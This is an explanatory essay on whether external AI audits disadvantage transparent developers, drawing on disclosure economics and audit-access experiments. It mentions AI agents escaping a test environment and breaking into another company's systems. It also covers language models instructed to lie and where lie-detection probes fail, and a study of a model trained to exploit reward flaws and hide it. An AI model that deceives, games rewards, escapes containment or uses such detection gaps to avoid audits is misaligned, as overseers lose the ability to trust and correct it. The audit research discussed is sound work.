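# Do External AI Audits Penalize the Most Transparent Systems?

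## The claim and what would count as a penalty

An external audit is an examination of an AI system by people outside the organisation that built or runs it. Regulators, hired firms, academics and journalists conduct these audits, and what they can find depends partly on what the owner lets them see. An owner who shows more gives auditors more to criticise. The question is whether this creates a disclosure penalty, meaning that an open organisation is treated worse than a rival that keeps an equally faulty system closed.

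Two hypothetical companies sell rival AI assistants for legal research. The open assistant shows the sources behind every answer and lets customers read a log of the steps that led to it. The closed assistant returns only an answer. A researcher with a free week can check the open assistant's citations against the court decisions and publish a list of those that do not support the answer. Testing the closed assistant takes longer because the researcher has to work out the correct answer to each question, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the system misread a source, picked a bad one or had none. At the end of the week, the researcher has a list of errors in the open assistant and very little about the closed one, even though the closed one may well be the worse product.

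### Audits, access and transparency

Some audits happen because the owner invites them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the US government that sets no date for the auditors to finish. An owner can limit what invited auditors are able to examine. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything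 non-public from their report.

Other audits are required by law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several such laws, including New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's Digital Services Act. The first requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the second requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Illinois has since passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

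Other audits are done without the company asking for them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits this outside scrutiny with leading to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of deployed algorithms. The work can be risky. Researchers at New York University who were studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order.

Researchers define "external" auditors differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the organisation hires it and "third-party" if not. Raji and colleagues reserve "external" for overseers with no employment or contractual tie to the organisation, which excludes hired firms. A broad sense that covers invited, legally required and uninvited audits suits this question better, since a penalty could arise under any of them. The size of the penalty may differ, because a company can bargain over scope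 and publication with an auditor it invites but not with a newspaper that decides to test its system.

Auditors also differ in what they get to look at. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the standard terms:

- Black-box access means that the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs.
- White-box access opens up the system's inner workings: its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour), its internal computations, and the ability to train it further.
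- Outside-the-box access covers material about how people built and use the system, such as documentation, source code, training data, logs and the results of internal tests.

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access and lets the auditor see some of the internals. The open legal assistant's log is outside-the-box material, but its citations are ordinary outputs that any user can read. A black-box auditor can therefore check much more of the open assistant than of the closed one, although the formal level of access to the models is the same.

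People often use "openness" to mean two different things. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A transparent developer is one that publishes substantial information about its systems and practices, whether or not it releases weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) draws this distinction in presenting the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose. Open developers disclose more on average, and IBM, which releases weights, scored 95 out of 100. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, were "quite opaque". Anyone can examine the internals of a DeepSeek model, but the company's risk assessments are not public. Another developer might keep its weights secret but publish long safety reports. Audits could penalize one of these developers and not the other,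 so evidence about open weights does not necessarily apply to published logs or failure reports.

Who receives the information also matters. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which opens a system to regulators, from "operational transparency", which exposes it to users and to the people it evaluates. Journalists and competitors cannot use material that goes only to a regulator. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that less transparent developers can exploit this by letting a government audit their model under a nondisclosure agreement. They gain some of the benefits of openness while their models receive less scrutiny.

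### The four links

The claim that audits penalise openness is really a chain of four claims.

1. Selection: auditors examine accessible systems more often than inaccessible ones.
2. Detection: access lets auditors find a larger share of the faults that exist.
3. Consequence: the findings bring the owner worse treatment than an equally faulty closed rival receives.
4. Retreat: owners respond by disclosing less.

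Any of these can be true while the next is false. Auditors might examine open systems more often but find no more problems there than elsewhere, or they might find many problems without any harm to the owner.

There is some reason to expect selection even before looking at any counts. Casper and colleagues observe that most academic evaluation of AI has historically used models whose parameters, data and methods were openly available. Raji and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose that they are using an algorithm at all, which makes it hard for auditors even to identify a target. Uninvited auditors are therefore very unlikely to examine a system whose existence is unknown outside the organisation.

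Open systems are not always more likely to be audited, though. *AI auditing* (2024) notes that regulators and law firms can have the legal authority to demand access, so they may be able to audit closed systems too. Some laws apply regardless of openness. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's audit duty falls on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Can Open Be Too Open?* warns that measures meant to encourage open-sourcing may leave open models with less scrutiny than closed ones.

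The argument about detection is mostly technical. A modern AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable at catching failures outside the usual test sets, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also adjust the system's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur think better of black-box testing and regard it as the minimum that every auditor should have, partly because the system indisputably produced any bad output the auditor finds. But they concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Extra access seems to help more on some tasks than on others, as Goyal and colleagues found,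 and experiments can measure the benefit directly.

Consequence is the easiest link to assume and the hardest to observe. It requires a customer, judge, regulator or editor to see the published faults without allowing for how thoroughly the system was examined. That is a plausible mistake. Fortune (2026) noted that the public sees only what AI companies choose to disclose and cannot know whether different companies evaluate risks consistently. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state their methods and level of access because nobody can interpret the results properly without that information.

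### An example with two systems

Suppose an open system has 100 faults and auditors find 60% of them. An opaque competitor has 200 faults, but auditors find only 20% because they have less to go on. The published reports list 60 faults in the open system and 40 in the opaque one. A buyer who compares the reports picks the opaque system, which has twice as many faults.

| | Open system | Opaque system | Equally faulty opaque system |
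|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Share that auditors find | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Faults in the reports | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Faults left if the owner repairs every reported one | 40 | 160 | 80 |

The reversal occurs because the number of reported faults equals the number of real faults multiplied by the share that auditors find. Auditors here find 60% of the faults in the open system and 20% of those in the opaque one, so the opaque system can have up to three times as many faults without its report looking worse. With 100 faults in the open system and 300 in the opaque one, both reports would list 60.

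Selection makes the distortion larger because the number of faults an audit would report is multiplied by the chance of being audited. If the open system has a 90% chance of facing an audit in a given year and the opaque one has a 30% chance, the expected number of reported faults is 54 (0.9 × 60) for the open system and 12 (0.3 × 40) for the opaque one, even though the opaque system is worse.

In principle, a reader could undo this by dividing each count by the share of faults found, so 60 ÷ 0.6 gives 100 and 40 ÷ 0.2 gives 200. But calculating that share requires the total number of faults, including those everybody missed. Researchers know the total when they have planted the faults themselves, but they usually have to estimate it for a commercial product.

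### The fair comparison

The reported fault counts of 60 and 40 show that reports can rank two systems in the wrong order. The difference between these counts does not measure a disclosure penalty, because the two systems differ in quality as well as in openness. The right comparison is with an equally faulty system whose owner disclosed nothing, shown in the last column of the table. That system also has 100 faults, but only 20 are reported, so openness accounts for 40 of the open system's 60 reported faults.

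Even those 40 count as a penalty only if they harm the open company, through lost sales, fines or a damaged reputation, in ways that the closed company escapes and the rewards of openness do not offset. The open company cannot fairly complain that its 60 faults were reported, because they are real and its users deserve to know about them. The unfairness is that the closed company suffers no harm from its 80 unreported faults, while its users continue to live with them.

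The ideal test would compare how the same system fares when its owner discloses and when its owner stays silent. This is possible only in an experiment, and among real companies several other differences can be mistaken for a penalty.

The most obvious alternative explanation is popularity. A product with more users generates more complaints, and complaints attract auditors. Raji and colleagues describe how regulators who cannot inspect everyone choose targets by estimated risk or by complaint. They also describe how complaints depend on who is inclined to file them. For example, people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods report fewer problems with their streets. If an open model has far more users than its closed rival, it may collect more criticism because more people have run into its faults. Popularity can also hide a penalty. If the closed product leads the market, the open one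 may receive fewer audits in total but still more than its number of users would predict.

Company size causes a subtler problem. The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an auditor and to publish both their approach to catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each new frontier model. A count of audits under such a law would show that companies that publish more are audited more, even though their openness did not attract the audits.

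Transparent systems may also have more or fewer real faults than less transparent ones. An organisation that publishes everything early may be releasing unfinished work, so its long list of reported faults would be partly deserved. Or cautious developers may be most willing to disclose because they have less to hide. Their systems would then look respectable in a simple comparison even if auditors were judging them more harshly than their quality warranted.

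Companies may also retreat from disclosure for reasons other than audits. According to Stanford HAI, the average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the scoring criteria changed in between and four low-scoring companies joined the list. Fear of auditors might have contributed. But David Robusto, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Tech Brew (2025) that secrecy brings a large competitive advantage, and that documenting every update takes time and money. Those motives would exist without audits. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. Evidence that audits cause retreat would have to show that owners cut disclosure after bad findings, and cut it more than similar companies that had none.

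Extra scrutiny can also leave the examined system better off. In the table's bottom row, an open owner who repairs every reported fault has 40 faults left, while the opaque system, which started with just as many, still has 80. Computer security specialists have for decades made a similar argument against the belief that hiding how a system works protects it from attack, as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that British and American government testers found safety problems in AI models that the developers then fixed before release. They expect companies that pass rigorous audits to gain an edge with customers and in public procurement. They also see a danger that, because participation is voluntary, only responsible developers will take part and bear the cost of audits.

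How long a study follows a company could decide its answer. A study that tracks an open company for a month after a critical audit may record only bad headlines, while three years of tracking may show a better product and more customers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a good outcome at Twitter. In 2020 users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later invited outsiders to look for bias in the system, and won praise for doing so.

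The same work describes a case in which the benefits of disclosure went to people outside the audited organization. DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants, gave outside auditors data and documentation about an algorithm it used, and the auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory impact. The affected students obtained recourse, while the immediate result for DUO was the adverse finding.

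## What economic models predict about disclosure under audit

One of the best-known results in the economics of disclosure implies that a disclosure penalty should not exist. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality for free, and buyers know that sellers know their own quality, buyers will take silence as a sign of the worst quality. Any seller whose product is better than the worst then has a reason to reveal its quality.

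Suppose ten AI developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each knows its own score and can publish proof of it at no cost. If all ten stayed silent, buyers would assume the average of 5.5, so developers with scores of 6 and above would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume the remaining developers' average of 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. The developer with a 3 would publish next for the same reason, followed by the one with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 would gain nothing by publishing, and buyers could infer its score from its silence.

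Economists call this process unravelling. If it operated among AI companies, the maker of the closed legal assistant described earlier would gain nothing from its short list of reported faults, because customers would assume it was hiding a terrible product. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A sceptical customer would wonder what the salesman had left out.

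Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is burdensome. Suppose publishing lowers each developer's payoff by 2.5 points. The developer with a score of 6 still publishes, because it ends up with 3.5 and would get only 3 by joining the silent group. The developer with a score of 5 would end up with 2.5, so it stays silent along with the four below it. Buyers value all five at 3, which is more than the two worst actually score. An audit can be a burden of this kind if publishing attracts one, since staff have to deal with the auditors and competitors get to read the findings.

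Unravelling also fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this situation in 1985, and Hyun Song Shin developed the analysis further in 2003. A developer that publishes no results on election misinformation may have found a serious problem or never run the test. Buyers rate it somewhat lower, but not at the minimum, so developers with bad results can hide among those with no results.

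### Audits aimed at selective disclosure

Neither of these exceptions needs an auditor. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, added an auditor after noticing that environmental activists were harder on companies that boasted than on companies that kept quiet. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for a campaign highlighting its renewable energy. Exxon, a loud sceptic about climate change, drew less of their attention. Lyon and Maxwell define "greenwash" as selective disclosure, in which a company publishes good results and withholds known bad ones.

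Their model works as follows.

1. A firm has two activities. Each succeeds with probability r and is then worth u to shareholders. Otherwise it fails and is worth d, which is less than u.
2. The manager has a probability θ of learning the outcome of each activity early. Investors know r and θ but not what the manager has learned.
3. The manager can publish all, some or none of the known outcomes but cannot lie about them, and wants the highest possible share price.
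4. An activist audits any firm that reports a success and says nothing about its other activity. If the manager was hiding a failure, there is a probability α that the activist discovers this and imposes a penalty P. The expected penalty for hiding a failure in this way is therefore αP.
5. Later, every outcome becomes public.

Lyon and Maxwell measure the strength of the audit threat as η = αP/(u−d), the expected penalty divided by the most a firm could gain from hiding a failure. A firm that discloses selectively faces no expected penalty when η is 0, and can never make a net gain once η reaches 1.

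In the model, the activist punishes only selective disclosure. A firm that reports a success and a failure faces no penalty, nor does one that reports a success and doesn't know how its other activity turned out. A silent firm never faces an audit, even if its manager knows of two failures. Lyon and Maxwell therefore assume selection, the first link in the chain, and derive retreat from it.

### A firm with one success and one failure

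Most managers in this model publish any successes and keep quiet about failures. The decision is harder for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, activities succeed 80% of the time (r = 0.8), and managers have a 50% chance of learning each outcome (θ = 0.5). An activity whose outcome is unknown then has an expected value of 0.8.

| What the manager knows | Probability | Expected value of the firm |
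|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| One success, other outcome unknown | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| One success and one failure | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| One failure, other outcome unknown | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Two failures | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without audits, the manager with a mixed record reports only the success. Investors cannot distinguish this firm from an honest one whose manager knows of a single success, and the honest firms are five times as common. Investors therefore price both at (0.40 × 1.80 + 0.08 × 1.00) ÷ 0.48, or about 1.67, well above the 1.00 that the firm with the mixed record would get by reporting everything.

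With an activist whose expected penalty is 1 (η = 1), reporting only the success brings a price of 1.80, because investors no longer expect anyone to cheat, but the expected penalty reduces this to 0.80. Disclosing both outcomes still brings 1.00. Silence groups the firm with those whose managers know nothing or know only of failures, and the average value of that group is 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.27. The manager therefore stays silent, since that brings the most of the three options.

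Audits have the opposite effect on a firm whose activities succeed only half the time. Investors expect less of it, so when it stays silent, they value it at about 0.73 if they think firms with mixed records stay silent and 0.67 if they think those firms disclose. Full disclosure is better in both cases, with a value of 1.00.

| What a firm with a mixed record reports | r = 0.8, no audits | r = 0.8, η = 1 | r = 0.5, η = 1 |
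|---|---|---|---|
| Only the success | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Both outcomes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When η is at least 1, firms with mixed records disclose everything if r is below 1/(2−θ) and nothing if r is above it. With θ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67, which lies between the two firms' values of r. A firm with a good reputation gains little from announcing another success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. A firm with a poor reputation gains more from announcing a success and loses less by admitting a failure, because the failure is less surprising.

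Weaker threats affect firms differently. The firms with r = 0.8 and r = 0.5 both greenwash, each reporting only its success, until the expected penalty reaches about 0.33. Beyond that, the firm with r = 0.8 mixes greenwashing with silence, and above about 0.53 it is always silent. The firm with r = 0.5 instead starts to disclose fully some of the time, and always does once the expected penalty reaches 0.50.

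So the model does predict that some of the better firms will stop disclosing. Lyon and Maxwell call these firms "uninformed greens" because they probably perform well but have incomplete knowledge of their own results. Mixed records make up only 8% of cases when r = 0.8, so the average number of outcomes a firm publishes falls only modestly, from 0.80 to 0.72. When r = 0.5, the average rises from 0.50 to about 0.63.

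The audit threat also helps honest firms. Investors value a firm that reports its only known success at 1.67 when others are greenwashing and at 1.80 when they have stopped. Investors even price the silent firm more accurately, overestimating its true value of 1.00 by 0.27 instead of 0.67. Someone who only counted published outcomes would see a loss of transparency and miss these improvements.

Better internal information makes silence less attractive because investors become suspicious when a manager who probably knows the outcome doesn't disclose it. If managers learn 90% of outcomes, the threshold rises to about 0.91 and the firm with r = 0.8 discloses its failure. As θ approaches 1, the unravelling argument applies again to firms with mixed records.

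The firms in the model have no reason to improve their information. Investors' initial valuation doesn't depend on θ, and a manager who later discovers a failure would prefer investors to think he might not have looked. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems, which track a company's effects on the environment. For the same reason, companies could respond to auditors by measuring less, and a count of publications would not reveal that.

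### Regulators that reward self-reporting

Unlike the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model, who follows a fixed rule, a regulator can choose whom to examine and how much to fine them to make disclosure worthwhile. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how to do this.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. The regulator examines 20% of all firms and fines each violator it finds $1 million, so each violator expects to lose $200,000. The regulator then offers a fixed fine of $200,000, with no examination, to any firm that reports its own violation. Violators lose nothing by accepting, and would prefer the offer if the fine were slightly lower. Breaking the rule still costs $200,000 on average, so the deterrent is as strong as before. If all 300 accept, the regulator has only 700 firms to check and can keep the 20% rate with 140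 examinations instead of 200.

Firms that dislike risk have another reason to self-report, since doing so replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one. Kaplow and Shavell find that self-reporting is even more valuable when examiners occasionally make mistakes. An examiner who misses violations has to examine more firms to deter the same number of violations, so each self-report saves more work.

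In a model where violations differ in severity, the regulator's best policy is to examine most often the firms that claim to have done nothing wrong, which is almost the reverse of auditing whoever discloses. The regulator examines firms that admit to minor violations less often, but still examines some of them because they may be concealing something bigger. It does not examine firms that admit to the worst violations.

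The savings depend on the kind of enforcement. Police officers at a roadside can watch every passing car, so drivers who confessed to speeding in advance would not reduce the number of officers needed. Each confession also takes time to process. When the authorities already know about a harm and are searching for the culprit, Kaplow and Shavell think the discount should be largest for those who come forward early, before there is much evidence against them.

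Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some violators don't report themselves because the discounts for doing so are often too small, or because they underestimate their chance of getting caught. Others have good reason to think that nobody will find them, and some don't know that they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin.

### Why a firm might avoid looking

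A serious problem for the theory is that violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model know the nature and size of their violations without having to investigate, as Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) note in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. Companies often have to investigate, and what they find can be used as evidence against them.

In the 1990s, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, paid for a review of its environmental record and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. It disclosed the findings, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that officials would otherwise never have known about. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model in which investigating a problem makes it easier for the regulator to discover.

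Suppose a firm's factory causes $100,000 of harm, which the firm could prevent for $60,000 if it knew about the problem. The regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the harm if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. With a fine of about $333,000, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $100,000, which equals the harm, so it chooses the $60,000 repair. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $50,000. That is less than the repair, even before counting the cost of the investigation, so the firm doesn't look and society loses the chance to save $40,000.

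Some problems cost more to fix than the harm they do. If the repair costs $150,000, a firm that investigates will leave the problem unfixed, and investigating will have doubled its expected fine from $50,000 to $100,000 with no benefit to the firm. Companies complain mostly about this second effect, but Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the first effect would discourage investigation even without it.

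The straightforward solution is to fine firms more if they haven't looked. Fining them about $667,000, and firms that have looked about $333,000, makes the expected cost $100,000 in both cases, so firms no longer save money by not looking. But regulators usually can't observe how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes.

- **How the regulator found the problem.** Firms that investigate leave records, so a violation that comes to light through a firm's own documents should bring a lower fine. In their example, 70% of the investigating firms that the regulator catches are caught through a revealing document, against 20% of the others. Fines of 1⅓ times the harm with a document and eight times without one make the expected fine equal the harm for everyone. (The article prints the lower figure as one-third of the harm, but the sums only work with one and a third.)
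- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** Only a firm that has looked can provide a verifiable report. With the numbers above, the regulator would charge $100,000 for a disclosed violation and $667,000 for one that it discovers itself. A firm that investigated and stayed silent would expect to pay 30% of $667,000, or $200,000, so it discloses.
- **Whether the firm would have wanted to fix it.** An extra fine applies to problems that any informed firm would have repaired. Criminal law often treats a violator more harshly for knowing about a harm, whereas this rule penalises not knowing.

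Pfaff and Sanchirico are not very enthusiastic about relying on disclosure, although regulators tend to choose it. A firm may confess to small problems to divert attention from large ones, and a firm that has never investigated may invent a moderate violation for the same reason. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that 91.5% of violations self-reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency concerned reporting or record-keeping, which is consistent with this worry. The regulator must also stay ready to inspect firms that report nothing. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) likewise concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but cannot eliminate them, because the threat of inspection must remain credible.

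The law on employee misconduct has a similar flaw, which Arlen (1994) analysed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. American companies are often liable for their employees' crimes however hard they tried to prevent them. If a company's staff commit ten frauds a year, the authorities detect 10% of them, and each detected fraud brings a $1 million fine, the company can expect to pay $1 million a year. If it then introduces monitoring that prevents four of the frauds but leaves records that raise the detection rate to 30%, its expected fines rise to $1.8 million, even though its staff commit fewer frauds.

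Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, add that a company's promise to report dishonest employees isn't very convincing under such a law, because employees know that once a fraud has happened, reporting it only hurts the company. They prefer a high penalty with a large reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even the reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that companies still have reason to prevent misconduct. They reject paying companies to report, partly because a company might encourage wrongdoing to collect the reward. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on an entire professional firm might discourage monitoring.

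If a regulator forgives every violation a company reports, the company has less reason to avoid violations. Evidence from American states seems to support this. Guerrero and Innes found that limited protection for environmental self-audits tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

### How well the assumptions fit AI audits

Parts of these models describe AI companies fairly well. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run, so they cannot tell whether a missing result was bad or the test was never run. This uncertainty stops unravelling and lets selective disclosure work. Developers also have to look for many of their systems' faults, so the self-auditing models fit them better than Kaplow and Shavell's does. An internal safety test can produce a document that a plaintiff could use against the developer.

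The assumption that disclosures are verifiable fits some kinds of openness better than others. Anyone can compare a legal assistant's citation with the court decision or run tests on downloaded weights. A safety score in a system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and failures, is harder to check, and as Fortune pointed out, outsiders cannot tell whether companies evaluate risks consistently. If buyers can't verify good results, a careful developer gains less by publishing them.

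The biggest mismatch between Lyon and Maxwell's model and AI audits is the activist, who leaves firms alone if they disclose everything. The researcher who checks the open legal assistant will publish its wrong citations whether or not the company tried to hide anything. In the worked example, the firm with r = 0.5 gets 1.00 by disclosing its failure and at least 0.67 by staying silent, so if publication brought criticism that lowered its payoff from disclosing by more than about 0.33, it would go silent too. The original model has no such penalty for full disclosure, so it can't show that honest disclosers escape one.

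Auditors may also struggle to tell whether a firm hid a failure or didn't know about it. If they punished both, a firm with r = 0.8 and one known success would have a 20% chance of being penalized. With an average penalty of 1 per undisclosed failure, reporting the success would be worth 1.60 instead of 1.80, still more than the 1.27 from staying silent. Honest firms would stay silent only if the average penalty exceeded about 2.6.

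"Full disclosure" is hard to define for a modern AI system. A firm with two activities can report on both, but an AI developer can't report on every possible input. Critics can nearly always name a test that is missing from a system card, so they may accuse a developer of selective disclosure even when it has published everything it knows.

Developers can't always avoid an audit by staying silent. The audit duty in Illinois depends on computing power and revenue, so it applies even to large developers that publish very little. In the example, a firm with r = 0.8 would do best to switch from silence to full disclosure if it expected to lose more than about 0.33 for silently concealing a failure.

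Models of self-reporting depend on an authority that can promise a lower penalty and keep that promise. A regulator can reduce the fine for an AI company that reports a failure, but it cannot stop customers from leaving or newspapers from running the story. If the company would lose more from those reactions than from the fine, even complete legal forgiveness may not make reporting worthwhile.

Investors in Lyon and Maxwell's model draw sensible conclusions from silence, unlike the buyer in the earlier example, who compared 60 reported faults with 40 and chose the worse system. If investors ignored silence, they would value a silent firm at 2r, the average for any firm with its success rate. Under a strong audit threat, firms with mixed records would then go silent whenever r exceeded 0.5, instead of the 0.67 in the example. How much AI companies cut back on disclosure may therefore depend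 as much on whether their customers notice missing information as on what auditors do.

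## Experiments on how much access helps an auditor

The example of the two systems assumed, for illustration, that auditors find 60% of the faults in an open system and 20% of those in an opaque one. Researchers measure actual detection rates by giving auditors different amounts of access to AI models whose faults the researchers already know, then checking how many each auditor finds.

Casper and colleagues expected access to make a large difference. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to work towards a failure step by step instead of guessing which inputs will cause one. The weights also let an auditor retrain a model to check for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display, or test it separately from the filters around it. Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, had claimed that there would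 always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but they based their own case on a review of techniques and did not measure how much more an auditor finds with deeper access.

### Varying access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured it for three audit tasks. In each one, a small neural network called a probe did the auditor's job. It received information from the model under audit and produced a verdict, which the researchers compared with the truth. They varied three resources:

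- **Access.** The least-equipped probe saw only the model's answer. The next also saw how confident the model was. Others saw the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back.
- **Data**, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make.
- **Compute**, meaning the size of the probe, counted in adjustable parameters.

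They ran every combination 64 times, so that luck in the training of a single probe would not decide the result.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open-weight language models |
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response? | Is this reply a lie? |
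| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, more access to the model hardly helped. The researchers trained classifiers to favour one group over another to varying degrees, and the probe had to estimate the gap. If the true gap was 0.30 and the probe estimated 0.25, its error was 0.05. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who has seen enough outputs can already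 estimate it.

On this task, Google's claim about input and output testing holds up fairly well. Casper and colleagues would object that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. The experiment can't test that objection because it defines fairness entirely by outputs.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer swaps the model's real response for its response to a similar input. For example, a lender whose model rejected an applicant might show the auditor the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to notice by choosing the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and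 perfect detection scores 1.00.

A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers have discarded. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is well short of reliable, though that average includes probes with as few as one query per model. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries.

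### Catching a language model in a lie

The lie-detection task used much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The model received a user's question about whether a statement was true, along with a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instruction.

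Nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the average score by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for some of the missing access but not all of it. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

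The share of lies an auditor would catch depends on both these scores and how many false alarms the auditor will accept. The scores can be roughly converted into that share by assuming that the probe's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for lies and honest replies, and that the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies.

| Transcripts for training the probe | Score without hidden layers | Lies caught | Score with one hidden layer | Lies caught |
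|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 22% | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.98 | 90% |

With 100 transcripts, the shares are very close to the 20% and 60% in the earlier example, so a closed model could tell almost three times as many lies as an open one before its audit looked worse. With 3,000 transcripts, it could tell only about 1.6 times as many. So the distortion is greatest when auditors have little data, as volunteers and small research groups often do.

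The gain from full access also varies between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral using only the text of the replies. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. If both companies had opened their models to auditors, the number of faults reported in Mistral's model would have risen much more than in Gemma, for reasons unrelated to how often the model lied.

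The advantage of access shrank when the researchers tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. The average score for a probe with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which under the same assumptions means catching about 15% of lies. When models lied by changing the answer they gave under neutral conditions, scores on two of the models fell to roughly chance, and adding hidden layers made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned features specific to one type of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

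The probes trained on replies that someone had already labelled as lies or honest answers, and an auditor of a new product rarely has such a collection. This seriously limits what the high scores mean for real audits. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same access, so the scores are minimums for what each set of resources allows.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

A researcher using a probe looks for a fault they have already named, but auditors often don't know what is wrong with a system, or whether anything is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this situation with a game in which four teams investigated a language model with a secret objective. Its makers had trained it to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that it was doing so.

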